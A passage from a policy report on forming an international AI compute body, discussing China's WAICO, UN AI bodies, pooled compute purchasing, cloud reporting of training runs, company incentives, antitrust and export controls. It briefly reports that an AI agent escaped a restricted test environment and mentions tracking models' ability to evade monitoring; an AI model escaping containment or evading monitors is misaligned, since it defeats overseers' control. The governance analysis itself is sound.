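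Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). On 6 November the standing committee of China's legislature approved the agreement (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to ratify and that 38 countries had become founding members. He also invited more countries to join (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

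The Russian government soon joined China in accepting the agreement, as Kazakov (2026) reported on 18 November in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed the resolution.

China and Russia both finished approving the agreement about four months after the ceremony. The first ratification of the Council of Europe's AI convention took more than 20 months. Part of the difference is that China's legislature rarely resists its leaders and Russia acted by government resolution. An agreement without inspections or limits also gives any government less to argue about at home.

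### Who signed

The table lists the founders named by China's foreign ministry and other sources. The ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives only a few. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, adds several in Central Asia.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
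|---|---|---|
| Asia | China, Cambodia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and probably two others | Brunei, Iran, Viet Nam |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa and eight others | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

AsiaOne counts ten African and 12 Asian signatories among the first 29. Its figures add up only if China is not one of the 12, so two Asian names are probably missing. Thirty-seven states joined on the two dates, so one more must have joined before Guo gave the total of 38.

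WAICO's founders have large populations but, apart from China, very little compute. China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Russia alone have more than a quarter of the world's people. But US companies, China and Europe together held about 95 per cent of the world's AI compute in October 2025, so WAICO's founders held at most a little over a fifth, and China's 15 per cent was most of that.

### Who stayed out

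No Western or strongly Western-aligned country was among the first founders, and India's World expects none to join. None of the five states that supply advanced chips appears in the table. A compute body with this membership could count the chips its members held, but not new chips at Taiwan's packaging plants, and it could not deny those new chips to outsiders.

The United States has its own programme for attracting partners. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said Washington wanted the world to use American AI technology, from the chips up. Initiatives such as Pax Silica offer trusted partners access. A US signature would have helped to legitimise a competing Chinese offer.

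Some critics in Europe object to the norms that WAICO may spread. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), from the Central European research institute CEIAS, collects expert views on the organization. In it, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that China uses bodies like WAICO to make state control of information look normal. Training officials and setting technical standards can do this gradually, without any formal rule. He wants European governments to take Serbia's membership as a warning.

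India's absence is more informative. India wants developing countries to have more influence over AI, and it hosted the first of the global AI summits held in the Global South. It sent officials to Shanghai but did not sign, which left it the only founding member of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, outside WAICO. India's World attributes the decision to poor relations with China and concern about Chinese influence in critical technologies. WAICO did not ask India to restrain its AI industry, so the obstacle was China's leadership of the organisation.

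Light duties give states one less reason to refuse to join a new compute body. But if a single great power sponsors the body, a rival may still refuse because joining would strengthen the sponsor. The UN or a group of smaller states might have recruited India on the same terms.

### What China offered

WAICO will focus on three kinds of work, according to CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). Its priority is to help members build their own AI capabilities through training, joint research, technical cooperation and easier access to AI technology and services. Second, it will match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encourage shared open-source projects. Third, it will support the UN's role and the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement among UN members on digital cooperation.

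China also assured members that they may continue to work with anyone else and that membership will place no "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development. Kazakhstan has already used the first of these freedoms. Its minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed both the WAICO agreement in Shanghai and a joint statement on AI cooperation in Washington, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*.

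President Xi Jinping announced more specific help at the conference. China would provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, along with cooperation centres for South-East Asia, Africa and BRICS. If about 130 developing countries shared the places equally, each could send about eight people a year. Training that many people could matter to a small ministry but would hardly change a country's AI industry.

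The announced help also includes no stated quantity of chips or computing time, which is what states with little compute lack most. China is badly placed to offer either because US export controls limit its supply of advanced chips, and giving chips away would leave fewer for its own developers.

### Why governments joined for benefits they could already get

Much of what China offered was open to non-members. Xi promised the training places to developing countries in general, and companies anywhere can download Chinese open-weight models. Indian start-ups use these models to cut costs, although India stayed out of WAICO. In the last week of June 2026, before WAICO had any members, Chinese models on the marketplace OpenRouter processed 25 trillion tokens (fragments of text), 78 per cent more than American models did.

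Governments may still expect members to receive better treatment. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks WAICO's appeal is that it could provide AI capabilities. She adds that changeable US policy may make China seem the more predictable partner. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, which gave governments that relied on American AI a new reason to want an alternative. Joining WAICO was an easy way to gain one, even if the extra help turned out to be small.

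Blablová doubts that WAICO adds much. On present evidence, she thinks it mostly groups together work that China already does with individual countries, and she notes that little is known about its funding. If she is right, many founders have formalised a relationship they already had with China, and their joining would be weak evidence of whether a new organisation can attract states that have no such relationship with its sponsor.

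The help also carries a risk of dependence. A country that adopts Chinese models, cloud services and technical standards may find them hard to replace once its engineers and public agencies have built systems around them. Sameer Patil of India's Observer Research Foundation warns that foreign suppliers, American or Chinese, can cut off access overnight. Members' freedom to work with third parties reduces this risk only if they keep more than one supplier.

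### What the agreement's rules may be

No full public text of the WAICO agreement has been found, so its most important rules remain unclear. CCTV News reports that the agreement covers the organisation's purposes, functions, structure, decision procedures and membership. India's World reports that WAICO will have a Council and a Secretariat. Neither report explains how members will vote, how the Council will choose its members or how a state may leave.

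The announcements also give no deadline for founding status. It remained available after the ceremony, since China counts as founders at least eight of the states that signed two weeks later. Guo's invitation in November left open whether a new member would still be a founder. Keeping the status open for a while was sensible because governments could see who had joined without losing the chance to be founders. A longer period would have given them less reason to join quickly, especially if founders receive nothing that later members do not.

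The agreement's entry into force is equally uncertain. The number of ratifications it needs does not appear in the Chinese or Russian announcements. In November, China was still talking about preparations and its wish to get the organisation running. Under the Russian resolution, the foreign ministry must notify the Chinese government of Russia's acceptance, which suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined.

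Governments could accept this uncertainty in an organisation that mainly offers training. They would need to know much more before joining one that could inspect their data centres. If a majority could impose new duties, a small state might be bound by a rule it had opposed. Requiring unanimity, however, would let any member block limits on compute. Anyone recruiting members for a compute body the way WAICO did should therefore publish the voting rules before asking states to sign.

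### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN avoided having to recruit members by opening two AI bodies to all its member states. The General Assembly set the terms for both in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses research on AI's opportunities and risks, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments and others to compare their policies. States can take part in the Dialogue without signing or ratifying anything.

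The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, so 72 of the 193 UN members did not take part. At its first meeting in March, the panel elected two chairs, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its preliminary report, the UN's *Предварительный доклад Независимой международной научной группы по искусственному интеллекту* (2026), followed in July. According to its summary, the report is meant to analyse the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism.

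Neither body can tell a government what to do with its chips. The General Assembly could create them by resolution because they impose so little on states. It could not create a duty to admit inspectors that way, since its resolutions do not generally bind states on such matters.

The panel could nonetheless help a later compute body recruit members. Governments that doubt the danger may trust the panel's assessments more than those of American or Chinese officials. The Dialogue could let states with little compute discuss a registry's terms before anyone drafts a treaty. Both would be more useful before the body is founded than afterward.

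Guterres has also proposed a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to give every country a minimum level of AI capacity. The fund would rely on voluntary contributions and pay for skills, data and affordable compute in developing countries. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100 chips, $3 billion would buy about 96,000 chips, or about 0.5 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips, even if the fund spent nothing on electricity, buildings or training. The fund could give many universities and ministries useful access to compute, but it would not let poor countries compete at the frontier.

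### Buying compute together

Steibel proposes a "Gavi for AI", named after the alliance that has pooled money from governments and foundations to buy vaccines since 2000. He says Gavi now accounts for more than a third of the vaccines bought worldwide each year. He describes three working groups that a compute alliance could copy. One would raise and account for the money, another would decide which equipment or services to buy, and the third would decide how to share them.

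Small buyers would gain bargaining power. A country that wants 500 chips has little influence over a supplier, but 50 such countries could place one order for 25,000. Alisson O'Beirne, a Canadian government official on the same panel as Steibel, made this argument for collective purchasing. The alliance's members could also share the expense of finding a site, negotiating contracts and hiring engineers, which a small country would struggle to cover alone.

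Vaccines are an imperfect comparison, because a vaccine maker can often fill a large order by making more doses at low cost. A chip manufacturer can already sell everything it makes during a shortage and has little reason to offer a discount. Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI pointed out that rich countries want more compute too. The alliance would be bidding against companies that announced more than $300 billion of AI investment in 2025, a hundred times the size of the proposed UN fund. It might do better to secure a guaranteed place in the queue than a lower price.

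Members would also have to agree on whether to buy chips or rent computing time. Lau-Schindewolf suggested reaching people through services they already use, such as WhatsApp, while countries built up their infrastructure. Elena Estavillo Flores, a former Mexican telecommunications regulator, thought local infrastructure would let engineers in developing countries do more with their own ideas. Rented computing reaches users sooner and needs no new power station, but local chips make a country less dependent on a foreign provider if it has people who can run them.

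Digital Watch reports one concrete commitment from the discussion, $10 million from Canadian and British development bodies for a network to widen access to compute. At the same H100 price, that would buy about 320 chips. A counterpart to Gavi would need far larger donors, and the most likely are the governments and companies that already hold most of the compute.

Such an alliance could be the start of a compute body. To account for its donors' money, it would have to record what it had bought, where each chip was and who was using it. Recipients would probably accept this reporting as a normal condition of aid. At first the record would cover only a tiny part of the world's compute, and the part least likely to be used to train a dangerous system. But it would give many governments experience with a common register, including some that would never have joined one for safety reasons alone.

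### Asking for more after governments have joined

Critics can reply that WAICO filled up because it asks for so little. Other recent initiatives fit that explanation.

| Initiative | Support | What it asks of supporters |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 117 votes for its proposed members in February 2026 | No new duties |
| New Delhi Declaration on AI | 92 countries by March 2026 | Voluntary cooperation |
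| WAICO | 38 founding members by November 2026 | Cooperation, with no "unnecessary" limits on AI |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 21 signatories by June 2026, with one ratification | Legal duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law |

The comparison is rough, since the initiatives also differ in who sponsors them and which states they are meant for. India, for example, supports the New Delhi Declaration and rejects WAICO, though both require little of states. But nothing in the table suggests that 38 states would have signed in Shanghai if the agreement had included inspections or a cap on training. WAICO is good evidence that governments will accept help with few conditions, but very weak evidence that they would accept limits.

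Supporters can answer that a body may add duties once its members know and trust one another. Some of WAICO's work could lead to such duties. The RCC lists harmonising technical standards among its functions, and members could begin by agreeing on how to measure compute and report large clusters. Blablová suggests that WAICO could also encourage stricter safety testing, which would be valuable because studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones.

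The promise of no "unnecessary" limits allows necessary ones, but members would have to agree on which limits are necessary. Governments that joined because of that promise may well vote against any limit. The founding members therefore partly determine whether a shallow agreement deepens.

A cap at 10^25 FLOP would also place nearly all the immediate burden on China. Most WAICO founders have no companies training models of that size, so the cap would forbid little or nothing they do today, and they could accept it fairly easily. Their acceptance would help prevent developers from moving to countries without rules. An open founding can win early agreement from many states, but a meaningful cap would still have to wait until the United States and China agree.

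As in a suppliers' club, help would encourage members to accept later duties only if it continued. Suppose a state receives computing time worth 1 unit each year. It would stay if the burden of reporting were 0.2 units a year, and probably if inspections raised the burden to 0.8. It would leave if a cap raised the burden to 3, unless it also valued other states' restraint and expected that restraint to end if it left.

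Founders could avoid some of this difficulty by attaching modest duties to compute from the first delivery. A government accepting 1,000 chips, for example, could agree to report their location and main uses, and to let the body check the report once a year. Getting the same agreement after the chips had arrived would be much harder.

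## How companies come to take part

Companies will own most of the chips the body counts, regardless of which governments establish it. They can't ratify a treaty, but they can lobby for or against one. From its first day, the body would also depend on their records.

| | Chip designers and makers | Cloud providers | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Nvidia, TSMC | Amazon, Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic |
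| What the body would need | Records of who bought each chip, and perhaps chips that can confirm their location | The identity of large customers and the amount of compute they use | Notice of large training runs, and access for outside evaluators |
| What the company could gain | Faster export licences and more countries to sell to | One reporting system, and no loss of customers to less strict providers | Rivals under the same limits |
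| What it could lose | Sales to non-members | Customers who want secrecy | Time, and trade secrets |

Some companies, such as Google, design chips, rent them out and train their own models. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, point out that the most advanced AI research takes place at or with a few very large cloud companies. They therefore want the rules to cover a company's use of its own data centres. Otherwise a developer could avoid reporting by owning the data centres it uses.

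These companies also want different things from governments. A ban on chip sales to China takes revenue from Nvidia but helps American developers stay ahead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports three US bills on chip controls, including the Chip Security Act, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Governments that invited industry to a founding conference would hear from both sides of that dispute.

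### How a cloud provider would report a training run

Heim and colleagues see cloud providers as intermediaries between governments and developers. Providers could protect their customers' models from theft, keep records, verify what customers are doing and, in some cases, end their access.

If a foreign company wanted to rent 40,000 H100 chips for ten weeks, the provider would first check its identity. A 2023 US executive order told the government to require such checks for foreign customers, and Heim and colleagues wanted to extend them to American customers who rent compute on the scale of frontier training.

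Once the work began, the provider would count the compute from its billing records, which would list about 67 million chip-hours for this customer. Multiplying the chip-hours by the chips' speed, and by the share of that speed the job reached, gives roughly 10^26 operations, which was the order's threshold for reporting a foreign customer's training run. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $134 million, so the provider would be unlikely to overlook the customer.

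The provider would also need to know whether the customer was training a model or running a finished one. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably tell from technical data on how the hardware is used, without reading the customer's code. The provider would then report the training run to the government. Under a stricter scheme, the provider would also compare the run with what the developer had declared, and refuse to serve a developer that lacked a licence.

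Providers can't currently confirm what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to its code and data. A customer could also divide a training run of 10^26 operations among four providers. Each would supply 2.5 × 10^25 operations, and none would see a run above the reporting threshold. An international body could catch this by adding the four reports together, if providers also reported smaller runs and identified customers in the same way.

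The US government has since revoked the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, which AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists as defunct. Newer rules put the duty on developers instead. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission when a model passes 10^25 operations. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

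American cloud rules have moved from safety towards export control. The November 2026 restrictions cover chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, and a provider can hardly comply without knowing its customers' identities. Many providers might therefore already check identities when a compute body is set up, but the body would have to persuade governments to require reports of large training runs again.

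Compute providers have a commercial reason to want reporting duties to be international. If only American providers had to report, customers who valued secrecy could switch to providers in other countries. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight could also make it harder for US providers to sell to foreign governments. A Brazilian ministry, for example, might not want the US government to know how much compute it uses. It might object less if the report went to a body that Brazil had helped to found.

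### What chip makers think of location checks and export limits

Chip makers have resisted compulsory controls on chips and their sale. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. That August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips should not have kill switches or backdoors, because attackers could exploit them. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia a few days earlier to ask whether its H20 chip contained any, so the company also had sales in China to protect.

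Nvidia has been more open to voluntary tracking. In December 2025 it described software that data-centre operators could choose to install to monitor their own chips, including which country they were in. Nvidia therefore objects less to the technology than to compulsory use and government control. A compute body could meet part of that objection by checking only the chips' location, having no power to switch them off, and sending the results to an international agency.

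The industry also opposed broad export limits. In January 2025 Nvidia called the Biden administration's plan to license AI chip exports worldwide "misguided", and the US Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the government had rushed it out without consulting companies. The Trump administration dropped the plan in May. That month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls on China a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years.

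Nvidia now sells few advanced chips to China, and a suppliers' club would cost it sales to other non-members as well. A body that included China might suit Nvidia much better, because it could reopen a market the company has largely lost. Nvidia might lobby for such a body, though American developers that want to keep China behind would probably lobby against it.

### What could bring companies in

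Easier export licensing would be worth most to companies that sell or install chips abroad. If $1 billion of chips lose a quarter of their value each year, six months in a warehouse waiting for a licence would cost their owner about $125 million. Founders could offer faster approval for shipments to member countries, since the body would already be tracking chips there, but the governments that issue the licences would have to agree.

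A single set of rules would also save companies money, but only if governments accepted a report to the body in place of the reports they require themselves. Otherwise, companies would have one more report to file. Not every company wants uniform rules. Amodei argues that a US federal law should set a minimum and leave the states free to go further in most areas.

Companies may also support a treaty because they would lose business if their country stayed out. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with states that have not joined. When the US Senate was debating ratification in 1997, American chemical manufacturers lobbied for it and warned that they could otherwise lose up to $600 million a year in exports. Chip companies might lobby their governments in the same way if members of an AI compute body agreed to buy from and sell to one another first.

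Companies can also find moderate rules more attractive when they fear harsher laws. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Washington is considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Companies that can satisfy the government this easily have little reason to ask for international inspectors.

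### Competitors who might not comply

AI developers probably have the most to gain from limits that also bind their rivals. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. He wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

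If a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay uses up almost half its lead, but it keeps the full lead if every developer waits six weeks. OpenAI has complained that acting alone puts it at this disadvantage. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and it said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

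These pauses suggest that developers will accept some loss without a treaty. But the developers chose the timing and length, and could end the pauses at any time. A binding limit would do much more harm to a company that complied while a competitor cheated, so developers would want strong verification of their rivals, though they may be less willing to have inspectors examine their own work.

### Trade secrets

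Anthropic's experience with an outside evaluator shows how difficult that could be. The research organisation METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

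METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the important evidence it had to leave out. A compute body could adopt that arrangement. Its inspectors would see the sensitive material, and its members would receive the findings and a list of what the company had withheld. But those inspectors would come from many countries, so a company would worry about foreign intelligence services as well as competitors.

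Data on compute is easier to share, but it also has commercial value. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute. OpenAI has published the pretraining results of its models. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. He thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern.

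### Competition law

Developers that agree with one another to slow down may break the law. Competition law treats agreements between rivals to restrict output with great suspicion, because they can raise prices and deprive customers of better products. Amodei published his first call to slow AI development in mid-September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. Just over a week later, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

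AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

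Specialists see less need for an antitrust exemption than the companies do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of competition experts whether Congress should write one, and almost none wanted it to (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Many preferred guidance from the agencies, such as letters in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance how it views a planned agreement. One expert recalled a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

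An intergovernmental body would largely avoid the problem. If governments agreed on a cap and wrote it into national law, each developer would only have to obey the law, without agreeing on anything with its competitors. This may be one of the best reasons for developers to prefer a public body to a private pact. It is also a reason not to let them vote on the cap, since competitors would then again be deciding together how much each may produce.

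### What role companies should have

International organisations have involved companies in several ways. At the International Labour Organization, each country sends two government delegates, one delegate for employers and one for workers, and all four can vote. Companies held shares in Intelsat, an intergovernmental venture. The International Telecommunication Union admits companies to its technical work but lets only states vote on its treaties. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies have no seat. They declare their activities to their own government, which reports to the inspectors' organisation in The Hague.

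One argument for giving companies a vote is that they know which records exist, how a customer might disguise a training run, and how soon a new chip will make a threshold obsolete. Another is that they could delay a body they thought had ignored them, for example by challenging its rules in court. A company that had helped write the rules would find it harder to call them unworkable.

Companies with votes could also write the rules to suit themselves. If complying cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 20 per cent. Large developers might therefore support expensive paperwork that kept small rivals out, and oppose a cap that affected only large developers. If changing a threshold took two thirds of the votes, companies with just over a third could block any change to it.

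In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while calling for a slowdown. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei compares Anthropic's outside evaluators to bank regulators, but evaluators invited by a company have no such power behind them.

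Companies should probably advise on technical questions and be required by law to supply data, while only governments vote on limits. Companies could still influence the body through their home governments and through former employees it hires because few people outside the industry know how to inspect a large cluster. The founding members could publish companies' advice and require new inspectors to sell their shares in AI companies. They should also include smaller developers and companies from importing countries among the advisers.

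### The developers' proposals of late 2026

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it.

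The proposal would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Those are the main things founders would have to negotiate.

On the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, undergo testing and audits, and give evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

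Amodei's proposed law is American. Under the wider plan he published in September, the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. It would therefore be asking China to cooperate without offering the benefit China would most want from a compute body. Amodei also considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks Amodei relies too little on other countries. Lifland expects that making AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. Lifland's forecasting group estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The estimates are very uncertain,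 but they suggest that voluntary steps by one company can't replace an agreement.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own pretraining results and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity does not measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, where developers reward it for solving problems well.

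A limit based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its more capable o3. GPT-4.5 predicted text better but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal scale of general ability, against o3's 149, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 predicted text almost equally well but scored 127 and 142.5. Kaplan adds that developers could make a model's perplexity look worse without weakening the model, and that limiting only pretraining would push them towards reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. He would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

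A cap on compute has some of the same weaknesses, since better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips. But outsiders can count chips without trusting the developer's own tests. A body governing compute could use those counts to decide which developers to inspect, and measures like Kaplan's to decide which models need stronger safeguards.

A cap on research would need more detailed accounts of how companies use their compute. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, but let them use the rest for safety research. Suppose the cap is 30 units of compute, and a developer uses 40 of its 100 units to improve its models. It could comply by moving 10 units to safety work, or appear to comply by relabelling 10 units as safety work. Westover and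 Sheffield therefore prefer to count doubtful cases as capabilities work.

These proposals suggest that two leading developers would accept some outside limits and supply some of the data needed to enforce them. That could make it easier to persuade the US government to support an international compute body. But none of the proposals is an offer to found one. They include no member states, headquarters or budget, and do not commit any company to report its chips to an international agency.

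### The Frontier Model Forum

Four AI developers, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced their own organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, on 26 July 2023 to promote safety research and share good practices. Five days earlier, they and three other companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Two of those three, Amazon and Meta, joined the forum in May 2024. In March 2025, the forum's members agreed to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

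The forum was quick to set up because it had few founders and they needed no parliament's approval. It admitted only companies that build frontier models and show a commitment to safety, so it was unlikely to grow very large. None of its first six members was a Chinese developer, and it had no power to inspect or limit its members' compute.

The White House accord of September 2026 attracted a somewhat different group. Open Magazine lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the meeting, and xAI and Nvidia were not among the forum's first six members. A president can offer companies influence over future law and threaten them with harsher law, while a group of competitors can't. Governments founding a compute body would therefore probably do better to invite companies directly than to wait for the forum to expand. They could still model incident reporting on the forum's information-sharing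 agreement.

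## Whether export controls draw governments in

An international body can use control over chips to attract members only if governments will change their policies to get chips. Export controls have tested this since October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Since then, some allies have copied the controls, some importers have accepted conditions to keep buying chips, and China has expanded its own chip industry. These allies and importers might also join a body governing compute. Chinese substitutes make membership less attractive because they reduce the value of the chips the body could offer.

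### How the Netherlands and Japan came to align

The United States imposed its October 2022 export controls alone, and most of the coordination with the Netherlands and Japan came afterwards, though the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes the controls as coordinated with both countries. American equipment makers lost Chinese orders as soon as the controls were imposed on 7 October. ASML in the Netherlands and companies such as Tokyo Electron and Nikon in Japan could still sell China machines that American rules did not cover.

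The Dutch government resisted at first, and trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher said in November 2022 that the Netherlands would not copy the American measures one for one. In January 2023 President Biden hosted the Japanese and Dutch prime ministers four days apart, and on 27 January officials from the three governments reached an unpublished agreement in Washington. Japan and the Netherlands then each wrote their own rules.

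| | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 31 March 2023 | 8 March 2023 |
| In force | 23 July 2023 | 1 September 2023 |
| Delay after the US controls | Nine and a half months | Almost 11 months |
| What now needed a licence | 23 types of equipment, for steps such as cleaning, etching and lithography | ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines and some deposition equipment |
| What companies could still sell to China | Older equipment | Older immersion machines, until September 2024 |

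The Netherlands had been holding back exports of ASML's EUV machines since 2019 at American urging, and in 2023 it also agreed to restrict the previous generation. Japan's controls covered more steps in chipmaking. Neither government's rules named China, so both could present them as general security measures.

The United States had several ways to apply pressure. ASML makes light sources in San Diego, and American law can reach foreign machines that contain American technology, so Washington could have tried to block some sales without Dutch consent. Both countries also depend on the United States for their defence. But they had their own reasons to agree. The Dutch government, for example, was worried about its technology being used in advanced weapons.

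It is harder to establish what the United States offered in return, because the January agreement is secret. One benefit became visible in December 2024, when the United States extended its controls to more equipment made abroad but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had comparable rules. Equipment made in South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel was not exempt. The exemption was a members-only benefit of a kind, although it only spared the two allies a restriction the United States had just created.

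Alignment also had drawbacks. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its rule, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two chip materials. Meanwhile, Chinese customers had used the delay to stock up, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023.

The episode is good evidence that the main equipment suppliers can align within a year and without a treaty when the United States pushes for it. It is weaker evidence of whether governments would join a compute body, because the United States used its hold over Dutch and Japanese machines, and over the two countries' security, rather than their need for AI chips. It also asked them to restrict a rival, whereas a compute body would ask them to report on, and possibly limit, their own data centres.

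### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's most systematic attempt to set conditions for importers was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | States | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies | No national cap |
| Middle | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 H100-class chips per country through 2027 |
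| Bottom | China, Russia and other states under a US arms embargo | Almost none |

A middle-tier government could double its cap to about 100,000 chips by signing an agreement with Washington to align its export controls and technology security with American policy. Companies could avoid the caps by meeting security standards. The largest American cloud providers, for instance, could build in the middle tier if they kept at least three quarters of their computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that tier. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the cap.

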